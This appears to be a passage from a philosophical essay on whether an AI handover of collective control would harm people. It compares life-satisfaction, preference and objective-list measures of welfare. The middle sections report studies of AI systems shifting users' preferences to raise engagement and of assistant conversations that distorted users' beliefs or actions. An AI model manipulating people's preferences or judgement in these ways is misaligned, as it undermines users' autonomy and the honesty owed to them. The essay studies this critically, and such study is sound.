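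A score can also recover without any change in how people feel, if they start using the scale differently. This can happen with the ladder because its top step is the best life that respondents can imagine for themselves. Suppose that, some decades after the handover, it no longer occurs to anyone that people could govern their own society, and the best life they can picture is one that people today would place at 8. They would then rate a life worth 6.4 on today's scale at 8, because it is four-fifths of the way up the new scale. On today's scale, the handover would still be slightly better than the present but worse than keeping control, which scores 7. The survey results would look the same as if life had improved to 8 on today's scale.

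Researchers can partly check for this by asking about specific emotions, since answers to "did you worry yesterday?" depend less on what people consider possible. They can also ask people to rate descriptions of other lives and see whether the same description gets a higher rating than it used to. But these checks only help measure how people feel, and someone who values control for its own sake would also want to know how much control people have.

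### The experience machine

Frey and Stutzer, who study happiness, warn against concluding that a society should maximise it, and argue that their results support attention to democratic institutions instead. The best-known philosophical argument that feelings are not all that matters comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks whether you would plug into a machine for life if it could give you any experiences you wanted. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain.

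Many people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine. According to hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse for the person living it, plugging in would be good for them. If they are right to refuse, something besides experience must matter. Nozick suggests that we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than one people have made.

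Even if everyone refused the machine, that wouldn't prove that life in it would be worse for them, because people sometimes choose what is worse for themselves. Nozick tries to remove one motive for doing so, concern for people left outside, by letting everyone plug in. But someone may still refuse because they think a life in the tank is shameful or pointless, without thinking that it is bad for the person who lives it.

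Hedonists also reply that our reactions to the machine are unreliable. We may worry that it will break down, although the story rules this out. We may also have a status quo bias, a tendency to prefer our present situation simply because it is ours. Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by reversing the story in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). Participants imagined learning that they had been living in a machine, and chose whether to stay or return to their real lives. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 87 per cent among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Far more participants should have chosen to leave if people cared only about contact with reality.

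Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the status quo from the choice. When he gave people a version of Nozick's original story, 84 per cent refused to plug in. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had to pick one for good. This time 55 per cent thought the machine was the better choice. These results weaken Nozick's argument considerably, because refusal depends so much on how the story is told. But they don't establish hedonism, since almost half still chose reality for the stranger even though he had enjoyed himself more in the machine.

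The experience machine is a weak analogy for handing control to AI systems, because people after the handover still have real friends, learn real trades and know who governs them. Someone could refuse the machine because its friendships are fake and still be content to let AI systems run the country. Showing that losing a collective say is bad in itself requires a further argument that control, or autonomy, is one of the things that matter besides feelings.

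Status quo bias could also distort people's judgement of the handover. People asked today would compare it with a life in which they have some control, while people asked afterwards would compare life after the handover with another change, which they might find frightening. Each group could prefer its own situation only because it is familiar. If a large majority opposed the handover beforehand and a large majority favoured it later, we therefore couldn't tell from this which group was right.

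## Measures of whether people get what they want

Suppose AI systems run a country but leave its elections in place. Citizens campaign and vote, and never learn that the results change nothing. They feel just as they would if their votes counted, so a measure of feelings shows no loss. But many want a part in governing, and they don't have one. If welfare consists in preference satisfaction, that can make them worse off even though they don't know it, because a preference is satisfied only if the world is actually as the person wants it to be.

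An author may want people to read her novel a century from now. If they do, she gets what she wanted, although she will never feel anything about it. A preference measure can therefore count a loss of control as a harm even if nobody notices it, depending on which preferences the measure includes and when they are assessed.

### Actual, informed and revealed preferences

The simplest version counts people's actual preferences, however ill-informed they are. This gives odd results when someone wants to drink from a glass without knowing it contains poison. Many philosophers and economists therefore prefer to count informed preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi proposed counting what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

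The two versions can give different answers about whether the deceived voters lose something. On the actual version they do, because they want their votes to count and the votes don't. The informed version considers what they would want if they knew how their country worked. A voter who cared about elections only as a way to get good hospitals might lose interest in voting if she learned that AI systems run the hospitals better than any government she could elect, but a voter who wanted a say for its own sake would still want one. On the informed version, then, whether people are harmed by losing control depends largely on why they want it.

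Economists often infer preferences from people's choices instead, and call these revealed preferences. This avoids relying on what people tell an interviewer, but choices show only how people rank the options they have. In the invented example, people can bring about only one collective arrangement after the handover, so no choice they make could show that they would prefer another.

Choices made on the way to a handover can also mislead us about what people want. A customer who picks an AI financial adviser because it is cheap and accurate has almost no influence on whether her society hands over its decisions, so she might pick it even if she would vote against the handover in a referendum. If a million customers do the same, an economist looking only at sales could mistake their purchases for consent to the handover.

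### Wants about distant affairs

Most people have some wishes about things that will never affect their own lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If all preferences counted toward welfare, the recovery would make Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe.

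One response is to count only preferences about one's own life. Events a person never learns about can still matter on this view. In another of Parfit's cases, a parent who has tried to give his children a good start goes into exile and never learns that their lives have gone badly, partly through his own mistakes. He has failed at something that was a large part of his life, and that seems bad for him even if he dies believing he succeeded.

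A preference about who steers civilisation could fall on either side of this line. If AI systems quietly make a town's democratic institutions irrelevant, someone who has spent thirty years building them up resembles the exiled parent. Someone who once remarked that humans should stay in charge, and then forgot about it, is closer to Parfit after he met the stranger.

The philosopher Mark Overvold suggested a more exact test in 1980. Roughly, a preference bears on my welfare only if what I want requires that I exist. My wish to have a vote that counts passes, since I can't have a vote unless I exist. My wish that humans should still be making the decisions in a thousand years fails, because they could do so even if I had never lived. In Bales's galaxy case, where people govern the Earth and AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way, most people's objections would probably fail the test too.

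The test is harder to apply to wishes about a group. People often want "us" to decide, meaning a group that includes them, but a country of fifty million would decide in much the same way without any one citizen. Strictly speaking, a citizen's wish still passes, because a group without that citizen would not be the "us" in the wish. But it seems strange that the result should depend on whether a citizen thinks "we should decide" or "humans should decide".

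If all of a person's desires count toward their welfare, a secret handover of control harms everyone who would rather humans stayed in charge and benefits everyone who would rather they didn't. A more plausible view counts only desires about the person's own life, so the handover harms mainly those who want a say themselves. That still includes many people, even if they never notice they have lost their say, and the size of the harm depends on how much they want one.

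### What people give up to keep control

Economists have tried to measure how much people want control by seeing what they will pay for it. In the experiment reported in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also estimated their own and their partner's chances of getting it right. Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

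Overconfidence is an alternative explanation, since people who overrate their knowledge will bet on themselves too often. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* separates overconfidence from a preference for control. Compared with people who had accurate beliefs and cared only about money, participants were 20 per cent more likely to choose the bet they controlled. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but 34 per cent of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

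*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) more directly isolates the value people place on the right to decide. Participants could make the decisions about a project themselves or delegate them to another person, and they stated the minimum effort from that person that would make them willing to delegate. At that level of effort, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive. Each option also amounts to a lottery with known prizes and chances, and participants later valued these lotteries on their own, with no decision attached. If they had cared only about the money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the delegation lottery about 17 per cent more, so they must have wanted something extra in return for giving up the decision.

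Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) found an intrinsic preference for making one's own choices among participants in a large online sample, but the preference varied substantially from person to person. A handover of control could therefore harm some people on a preference measure and benefit others, even if it had the same effect on everyone's circumstances.

People may also be satisfied with very little control. According to *Don't patronize me!*, an experimental paper on wanting to be the author of an outcome, people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly influence the prediction. If the same holds for government, AI systems could meet most of citizens' demand for a say by leaving them a few minor decisions. If the demand is really for a feeling of control, a sham election would satisfy it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a paper on AI advisers and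 delegates in negotiation, describes users as trading off the quality of the outcome against "perceived control".

In the invented example, people who keep control have a life satisfaction of 7 instead of the 8 they would have after the handover, a sacrifice of 12.5 per cent. That is within the range Owens and colleagues found, but the match is weak evidence. Their participants gave up small sums of money for control over a personal bet, and nobody knows whether people would give up the same proportion of their life satisfaction for a share in collective decisions. One vote among millions gives a person far less control than answering a quiz question does, but the decisions matter much more.

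Opinion surveys include direct questions about AI, but respondents don't have to pay for anything. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 55 per cent of American adults and 57 per cent of AI experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which is again personal control. An October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, came closer to measuring views on collective control. It found that 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all. But someone may want AI to be controllable only because they fear what it would do otherwise, so this result doesn't show whether respondents would object to a handover that went well.

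### When the wants change

The invented example can show what happens if people mostly stop caring about having a say. Suppose people today give having a say a weight of 0.3 and life satisfaction a weight of 0.7, as in the ten-step handover. For simplicity, life satisfaction stands for everything else they want. Suppose also that after some decades under the handover, the weight on having a say has fallen to 0.05.

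| Weight on having a say | Today | Control kept | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.70 | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 6.90 | 7.60 |

Keeping control scores 0.8 points higher than the handover with today's weights and 0.7 points lower with the later weights. The two are equal when the weight on control is one-sixth, a little over half of what it is today, so the verdict can change while people still care about control.

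The AI systems govern the same way in both rows. A statistician who scored each generation by its own weights would compare 5.7 today with 7.6 after the handover and report a gain of 1.9. By today's weights there is a loss of 0.1, so the whole apparent gain arises because people have stopped wanting something they no longer have.

An example from Parfit suggests that this is not a real gain. Someone offers to make you addicted to a drug that brings no pleasure, and to supply it free every morning for the rest of your life. Each day you would have a strong new desire and satisfy it. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, you should accept, but almost nobody would think the addiction an improvement. Parfit instead counts people's preferences about how their lives go as a whole, and most of us would prefer a life without the addiction.

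However, losing a desire is somewhat different from acquiring one. A man of forty who stops wanting to be a professional footballer is probably better off for it, and we don't usually judge his life by the wishes he had at fifteen. So we need some way to distinguish a change like his from one that merely hides a loss.

### Whose weights count

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to the available options. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning by experience that one likes something. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and he has neither tasted the grapes nor decided to stop wanting them.

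Elster also offers a partial test. If someone wants what they have and is free to have something else, necessity can't have produced the want. The retired footballer might fail this test, since he is too old to play. People after the handover would fail it, because they can't take back control of collective decisions. Their contentment is therefore weak evidence that the handover was good for them. Failing the test doesn't prove that their contentment is adaptive, though, since they might have come to the same view with every option open.

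Amartya Sen is concerned with people who have adjusted to severe deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. Sen concludes that people who have learnt to expect little may not complain, and that their silence is a poor guide to how they are doing.

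The widows' situation is only partly comparable to a benign handover. A doctor could have examined the widows to find out whether they were ill, but we can't establish that citizens are harmed by lacking political influence after a handover unless we have already decided that influence is good for people who don't want it. Elster's approach avoids this circularity because it depends on how the preference arose, whereas Sen's cases persuade us largely because we already know that illness is bad.

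Critics say that correcting preferences at all risks paternalism. It could mean telling citizens who rate their lives at 8 out of 10 that they are worse off than they think, because their great-grandparents would have minded their situation. The citizens could reply that their great-grandparents' attachment to voting also came from a particular upbringing. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that preferences formed by adjusting to one's situation can still be a good guide to welfare if the person would endorse them on reflection. By that standard, the citizens may well be right about how well off they are.

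Measuring a loss doesn't commit anyone to forcing people to take their power back, so paternalism is a stronger objection to some policies than to the measurement. The objection also applies most clearly after the change has happened. Before then, planners can consult only people who give a weight of 0.3 to having a say. Disregarding those people because their descendants will feel differently is also paternalistic, and there is reason to distrust that argument because it benefits whoever can influence the descendants.

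### AI systems that change what people want

Nobody arranged for the fox in Elster's fable to give up on the grapes, but an AI system that serves people's preferences may also be able to change them, and sometimes that will be the easier way to get a high score. In the invented example, moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.05 raises the handover's score by 2 points. To get the same score with the original weights, the AI systems would have to raise life satisfaction from 8 to nearly 10.9, which is above the top of the scale.

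Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement shifted the users' tastes in ways that made engagement easier to obtain. The systems did this less when the researchers penalised shifts beyond those a safer recommender would have produced, but this method requires someone to choose the safer recommender.

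*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, compares eight possible objectives for an AI system when a person's preferences can change. If the system serves the person's preferences at each moment, it has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Serving only the initial preferences prevents people from changing their minds for good reasons. Serving the final preferences rewards the system for any change that leaves the person easy to please. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious.

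One of the cautious rules permits an action only if the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might have. If "today" is the result of doing nothing, keeping control passes because it beats today in both rows of the table. The handover narrowly fails because it scores 5.6 at the original weights, while today scores 5.7. If the handover raised life satisfaction to 8.2 instead of 8, it would score 5.74 and pass, even though people with the original weights would still much rather have kept control.

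Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that systems built to do what people intend will tend to reduce people's power to set their own goals. They point out that people's intentions are partly a product of their surroundings, which will include AI systems. In their simulations, an AI system could change people's goals drastically even when its influence on their values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They propose hard limits on that influence and want designers to make protecting human agency a separate goal.

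Mitelut and colleagues anticipate and reject the objection that a system that respected people's wishes would preserve their agency because they already want to keep it. The example supports them, since a system that values people's having a say only as much as they do will protect it only while they value it highly. Their stronger claim, that depleting agency eventually becomes the simplest solution for such systems, is less secure. It assumes that a system can easily change what people want and that nothing in its training discourages this. Simulations of simple environments can't establish how often both assumptions will hold.

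Another approach is to keep scoring by the person's initial goals. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice, to a person who comes to rely on it more with use. Someone who asks for driving directions, for example, may stop checking them and a year later be unable to find the way alone. Oberman's disempowerment index is:

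disempowerment = what the person could have attained without the adviser − what they can expect after following its advice

Both terms use the utility the person had at the start. If "today" stands for life without the adviser and the weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7, the corresponding figure for the handover is 5.7 − 5.6 = 0.1. A fall in the weight to 0.05 wouldn't change this figure. But this doesn't settle whose weights should count, because the person's wants never change in the model. Oberman leaves changing wants to future work.

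### Deference in conversations with Claude

Evidence of how ordinary use of AI assistants affects people's judgement is only beginning to appear. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

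The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is narrower than losing control over one's circumstances. A prisoner who sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values is not disempowered in this sense, and citizens after a handover of control needn't be either. The study therefore covers whether people's wants are still their own, but not whether they get what they want.

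A single conversation rarely shows what someone's real values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that government agents are stalking him (reality distortion), declare a user's partner "toxic" when asked for a verdict (value judgement distortion), or write every message in a courtship and tell the user to wait three or four hours before replying (action distortion).

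To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely, namely the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the research:

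| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at the observed rate an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Severe vulnerability, the most common amplifying factor, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Distortion potential generally rose with the severity of each factor.

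As a check on the ratings, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched 74 per cent of the 350 labels exactly and came within one level on 96 per cent. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate test, the initial screening wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

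The estimates for the rarest categories are the least certain. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one conversation in 10,000 as severe for action distortion, more than half of the reported severe cases would be errors. A test on 50 conversations couldn't detect an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". They found no signs of distorted value judgements, which is unsurprising, since a person whose values have shifted may have no reason to complain. These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret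 following advice won't return to the same conversation to say so.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10 per cent. Conversations on high-risk topics became more frequent, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics doesn't fully explain the increase.

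The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or perhaps fewer people sent feedback about simple failures as the models improved, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

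### What approval ratings cannot show

In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of distortion. This is the study's most awkward result for preference measures. It held across topics, so it isn't simply that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than requests for help with code.

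In most of these conversations, users asked Claude for a verdict on a quarrel or the exact words of a text message, and Claude supplied it. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their autonomy. Judged by their actual preferences at the time, most of them were well served. If a thumbs up counts as a revealed preference, their ratings are evidence that they preferred to defer to Claude.

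Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the advice against their own values, or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. This looks like the gap between actual and informed preferences, since people seem to have learned afterwards what they really wanted. The result for value judgements is doubtful, however, because Sharma and colleagues could not find any clear examples to test the classifier for them.

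Even the regret over actions is hard to interpret, because many of the messages had ended in rejection or a worse quarrel. Someone whose love letter from Claude succeeded would have deferred to Claude just as much, but would have had much less reason to write back that the letter wasn't really theirs. Some of the apparent regret over lost autonomy may be disappointment with the result.

Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them still gave above-average ratings. They were judging the conversation by beliefs it had helped to form, so their approval is weak evidence that it was good for them. Citizens who had come to give a weight of 0.05 to having a say would be in a similar position if asked to rate the handover.

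The ratings are also limited because they come only from people who choose to give feedback, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows whether the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves just as highly. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, in which case a measure that excluded them would leave out something people want.

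The ratings would do the most damage if developers trained AI systems on them directly. Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the model choose the best. Creating more replies to choose from did not much change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. The model therefore favoured disempowering replies less than the users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent them.

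## Objective lists that include autonomy

If welfare is measured by preference satisfaction, losing a say harms people less as they stop wanting one. Anyone who thinks the harm stays the same needs an objective list, on which having a say can be good for people whatever they feel or want. Parfit (1984) explains how such lists differ from preference theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

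Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated and losing liberty or dignity. A preference theorist can agree that deception is usually bad for people, but would say this is because they don't want to be deceived. On a list theory, people want to avoid deception because it is bad for them, and it would still be bad for them if they stopped minding.

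The philosopher James Griffin and others include autonomy, though Parfit's examples don't name it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as the "informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself". Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* lists autonomy alongside pleasure, friendship, significant achievement and important knowledge. On his working definition, a person's life contains autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has considered those judgements at least once. She would lack autonomy if someone else severely restricted her options, or controlled her choices by controlling her values.

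### A part of welfare or a cause of it

If autonomy is itself a part of welfare, people who lose it to AI systems lose something good for them, even if the systems supply everything autonomy normally brings. They would be no worse off if autonomy, like money, were good only for what it brings.

Hooker tests whether something is part of welfare by comparing two imaginary lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of it. If two lives contain equal pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge, but one is more autonomous, he thinks the more autonomous life seems better for the person living it. He thinks the best explanation is that autonomy is good for that person in itself.

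One might object that nobody can add autonomy to a life without adding other goods too. Hooker replies that people who choose for themselves also lose friends, miss pleasures and fail at projects, so the gains and losses in other goods could cancel out.

That reply works, but the test still relies on the judgement that the more autonomous life is better, and Hooker has little to offer someone who finds the two lives equally good. Our reactions may also be unreliable. In ordinary life, people who can't choose for themselves often fare badly because others choose badly for them, and it is hard to ignore this when imagining a case where the choices turn out just as well. But hedonism and preference theories depend on such judgements too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

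Critics call it elitist to claim that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit people only when they want or enjoy them. But on that theory, citizens who no longer cared about having a say would lose nothing by lacking one, so it would miss the same loss that a preference measure misses.

Hooker rejects this restriction. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years before realising that it is one of the most significant things in her life. She was better off all along than she thought, and would have been even if she had never realised it. By the same reasoning, contented citizens could be worse off than they think.

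### Adding up the goods

Even if the handover reduces one part of people's welfare, it may increase another. The simplest way to combine the goods is the weighted sum used in the earlier examples, which gives weight w to people's share in collective decisions and 1 − w to life satisfaction. For now, the share stands for autonomy, and life satisfaction stands for everything else on the list.

Unlike the weights in a preference measure, w does not change when people's wants do. The results for three values of w are:

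| Weight w | Today | Control kept | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

As with the preference weights, the handover is worse than keeping control if w exceeds 1/6. Compared with today, people lose 5 points of share and gain 2 points of satisfaction, so the handover is worse only if 5w > 2(1 − w), or w > 2/7 (about 0.29). Between these values, whether the handover counts as harm depends on the baseline, because it is worse than keeping control but better than today. Hooker gives no weights, but if his five goods counted equally, autonomy's weight would be 1/5, which is in this range.

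Weighted sums fit the way people make many decisions. Someone offered a well-paid job far from her friends may weigh the salary against the friendships, and she would go if the salary were high enough. But the weights don't follow from the list, and setting them by asking people how much they value having a say would turn the list back into a preference measure. The thresholds also depend on how much control people have to begin with. If their share today were 2 instead of 5, and stayed at 2 if they kept control, the thresholds would rise to 1/3 and 1/2.

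Another problem is that a plain weighted sum treats every point of a good as equally valuable. Hooker argues that each good brings less benefit the more of it a life already contains. Someone with many achievements and no friends would gain far more from a first friendship than from another achievement. This supports the assumption, made earlier for the ten small steps, that losing the last of their say harms people more than losing the first part.

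Replacing each score in the example with the square root of ten times that score leaves 0 and 10 unchanged but makes the first few points count for more. The handover is then worse than keeping control if w exceeds about 0.08, and worse than today if w exceeds about 0.14, so a weight of 1/5 makes it a harm on both baselines. People who agree on the list and the weights could still disagree about the handover because they disagree about how quickly the benefits diminish.

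### Minimum levels

Another rule sets a minimum for each good, and more of one good cannot make up for a shortfall in another. If the minimum share in collective decisions is 1, today's world and the scenario in which humans keep control both pass, while the handover fails even if life satisfaction rises to 10.

This rule reflects the idea that a good life needs some of everything important. We might pity a rich and famous man who has never had a friend, and doubt that more money or fame would help him. A stronger version makes autonomy a condition for benefiting from other goods at all. Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* argues similarly that friendship, wisdom and creative work "cannot be delivered to us ready-made", because people have to pursue them for themselves. This is plausible for personal autonomy, since a friendship someone else conducted for you would hardly be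 yours, but less so for a share in government, since people can make friends without one.

Hooker rejects the idea that goods count only in combination. He imagines a man, Ajay, who is introduced to a drink and savours it every night before bed. The drink has nothing to do with Ajay's goals, but it makes his life slightly better. Hooker also says that we feel sympathy for people who lack one of the five goods and don't have enough of the others to make up for it, which suggests that having enough of the others can make up for the lack.

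A minimum also treats nearly identical cases differently, since a share of 1.0 passes and a share of 0.9 fails. AI systems could satisfy the rule by leaving people just enough decisions to reach the minimum. The rule also needs a way to rank lives that fall below the minimum. A subject of an absolute monarch has no share in collective decisions in either a famine or a good year, and a measure that recorded only that he failed the minimum both times would not show that he was worse off in the famine.

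### Strict priority

The most demanding rule ranks outcomes by autonomy and uses other goods only to break ties. Keeping control then ranks above today, because the share is 5 in both and satisfaction is higher if control is kept. The handover ranks below both. Even the first of the ten small steps towards it would be a harm, however much satisfaction rose, because it lowers the share from 5 to 4.5.

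Some support for strict priority comes from cases where adding up small goods gives a strange answer. Parfit imagines choosing between fifty years of extremely high quality and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add the days together, the long life is better once it is long enough. Parfit does not believe this. He is arguing against adding up satisfied desires, but adding up other goods leads to the same problem.

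However, these cases show at most that some goods outrank trivial pleasures. Hooker allows that no amount of passive pleasure may be worth choosing over a *significant* amount of other goods. This is much weaker than the claim that the smallest loss of autonomy outweighs any gain in health, friendship or knowledge. If autonomy had strict priority, a society that gave up a little of its say in decisions in return for curing every disease would have harmed itself. People who agreed to binding arbitration or a strict training programme would also be mistaken whenever it left them less autonomous overall, however much they gained in other ways.

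### The happy slave

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) claims that losing autonomy is a harm for which "no reward can adequately compensate". He imagines an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do a wide range of human tasks, that is far cleverer than people and acts in their best interests. It would decide what they ate, whom they dated and what work they did. People who chose for themselves would get worse results, so most would stop choosing, and Krook compares those who stopped to happy slaves.

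Defenders of slavery in the American South argued that food, shelter and contentment made up for the loss of freedom. George Fitzhugh claimed in 1857 that the South's slaves were the happiest people in the world. Krook answers that nobody in captivity can be truly happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

Douglass's testimony is a good reply to Fitzhugh, but it doesn't support Krook's claim about compensation. If the slaves were miserable, they never received the supposed reward, so we can't conclude from their case that the reward was too small. A measure of feelings would also count their slavery as a harm, provided it recorded their feelings accurately. To test Krook's claim, we have to imagine a slave who really is happy.

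Most people would still think something is terribly wrong in that case. This might be because the slave's life is going badly for him, or because nobody may own another person, however well that person's life goes. *A Right of Self-Termination?*, by the philosopher David Velleman, argues that respect for someone's autonomy may require us to defer to his considered judgement about his own good even when we have reason to think he is mistaken. Someone who overrides that judgement can therefore wrong him while making him better off. Likewise, the owner could be wronging the happy slave without lowering his welfare.

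Hooker suggests asking whether we feel sorry for the slave. Anger at the owner is a response to the wrong, but sympathy for the slave makes sense only if we think his life lacks something that would be good for him. Many of us would feel sorry for him, so the case gives some support to autonomy as a part of welfare. That support is limited because real slavery involved beatings and the separation of families, and some of our sympathy may be for its real victims. The owner could also turn cruel at any time, which is a separate objection about dependence on another's goodwill.

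Even if the happy slave is worse off for lacking autonomy, it doesn't follow that no reward could make up for it, since a very large loss can still be compensated. Krook's other examples count against the strongest reading of his claim. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Riding in one means giving up some control, but many people would accept that for so much safety. He also compares life under AGI to conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian power over the decisions of someone who can't make them well. Conservatorship exists because courts think protection sometimes justifies a loss of autonomy.

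Krook could reply that his claim concerns the complete loss of autonomy, when our lives are "no longer our own to command". His claim would then require a minimum level of autonomy instead of giving autonomy strict priority, which would be much easier to defend. But his argument would then not cover the handover in the invented example, because people there still choose their own meals, partners and work.

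### Directing one's life and directing society

A person's share in collective decisions may not count as autonomy. Hooker's definition concerns a person's options and how she chooses among them, and it doesn't require her to influence society. In the handover column, each person has 256 personal goals within reach, compared with 64 today. If those goals include important ones, the handover makes people more autonomous in Hooker's sense.

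Most people today arguably direct their own lives without controlling the society they live in. Someone who moves abroad for work may be unable to vote in her new country, but she still chooses her friends, her home and how to spend her evenings. We might think it unfair that she can't vote and still think that she directs her own life. Citizens who can vote have only slightly more influence, since one vote among millions almost never changes a result.

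Still, personal choices depend on collective ones. Laws and public spending help determine which jobs exist, where people can live and what schools teach. Someone who helps decide which options are available has more control than someone who only chooses freely among them. But this argument makes a share in collective decisions valuable mainly as a means to better personal options, and the AI systems in the example provide four times as many of them.

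Some philosophers think collective self-government has value of its own. They think of autonomy as being the author of one's life, which includes sharing in decisions about how to live together, since people live much of their lives together. On this view, taking part matters even though one vote rarely changes the outcome. A singer in a large choir doesn't determine how it sounds, but she helps make the music, and she would lose something if a recording replaced the choir, even if the recording were better.

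The analogy is attractive, but it fits some citizens better than others. Singers practise together and care about the result, while many citizens pay little attention to politics and some never vote. A list theorist can reply that sharing in self-government is good for them anyway. Hooker's sympathy test gives that reply little support, because few people feel sorry for a neighbour just because she ignores politics. We would probably feel more sympathy for someone barred from voting, but some of that sympathy may again be a response to the wrong done to her.

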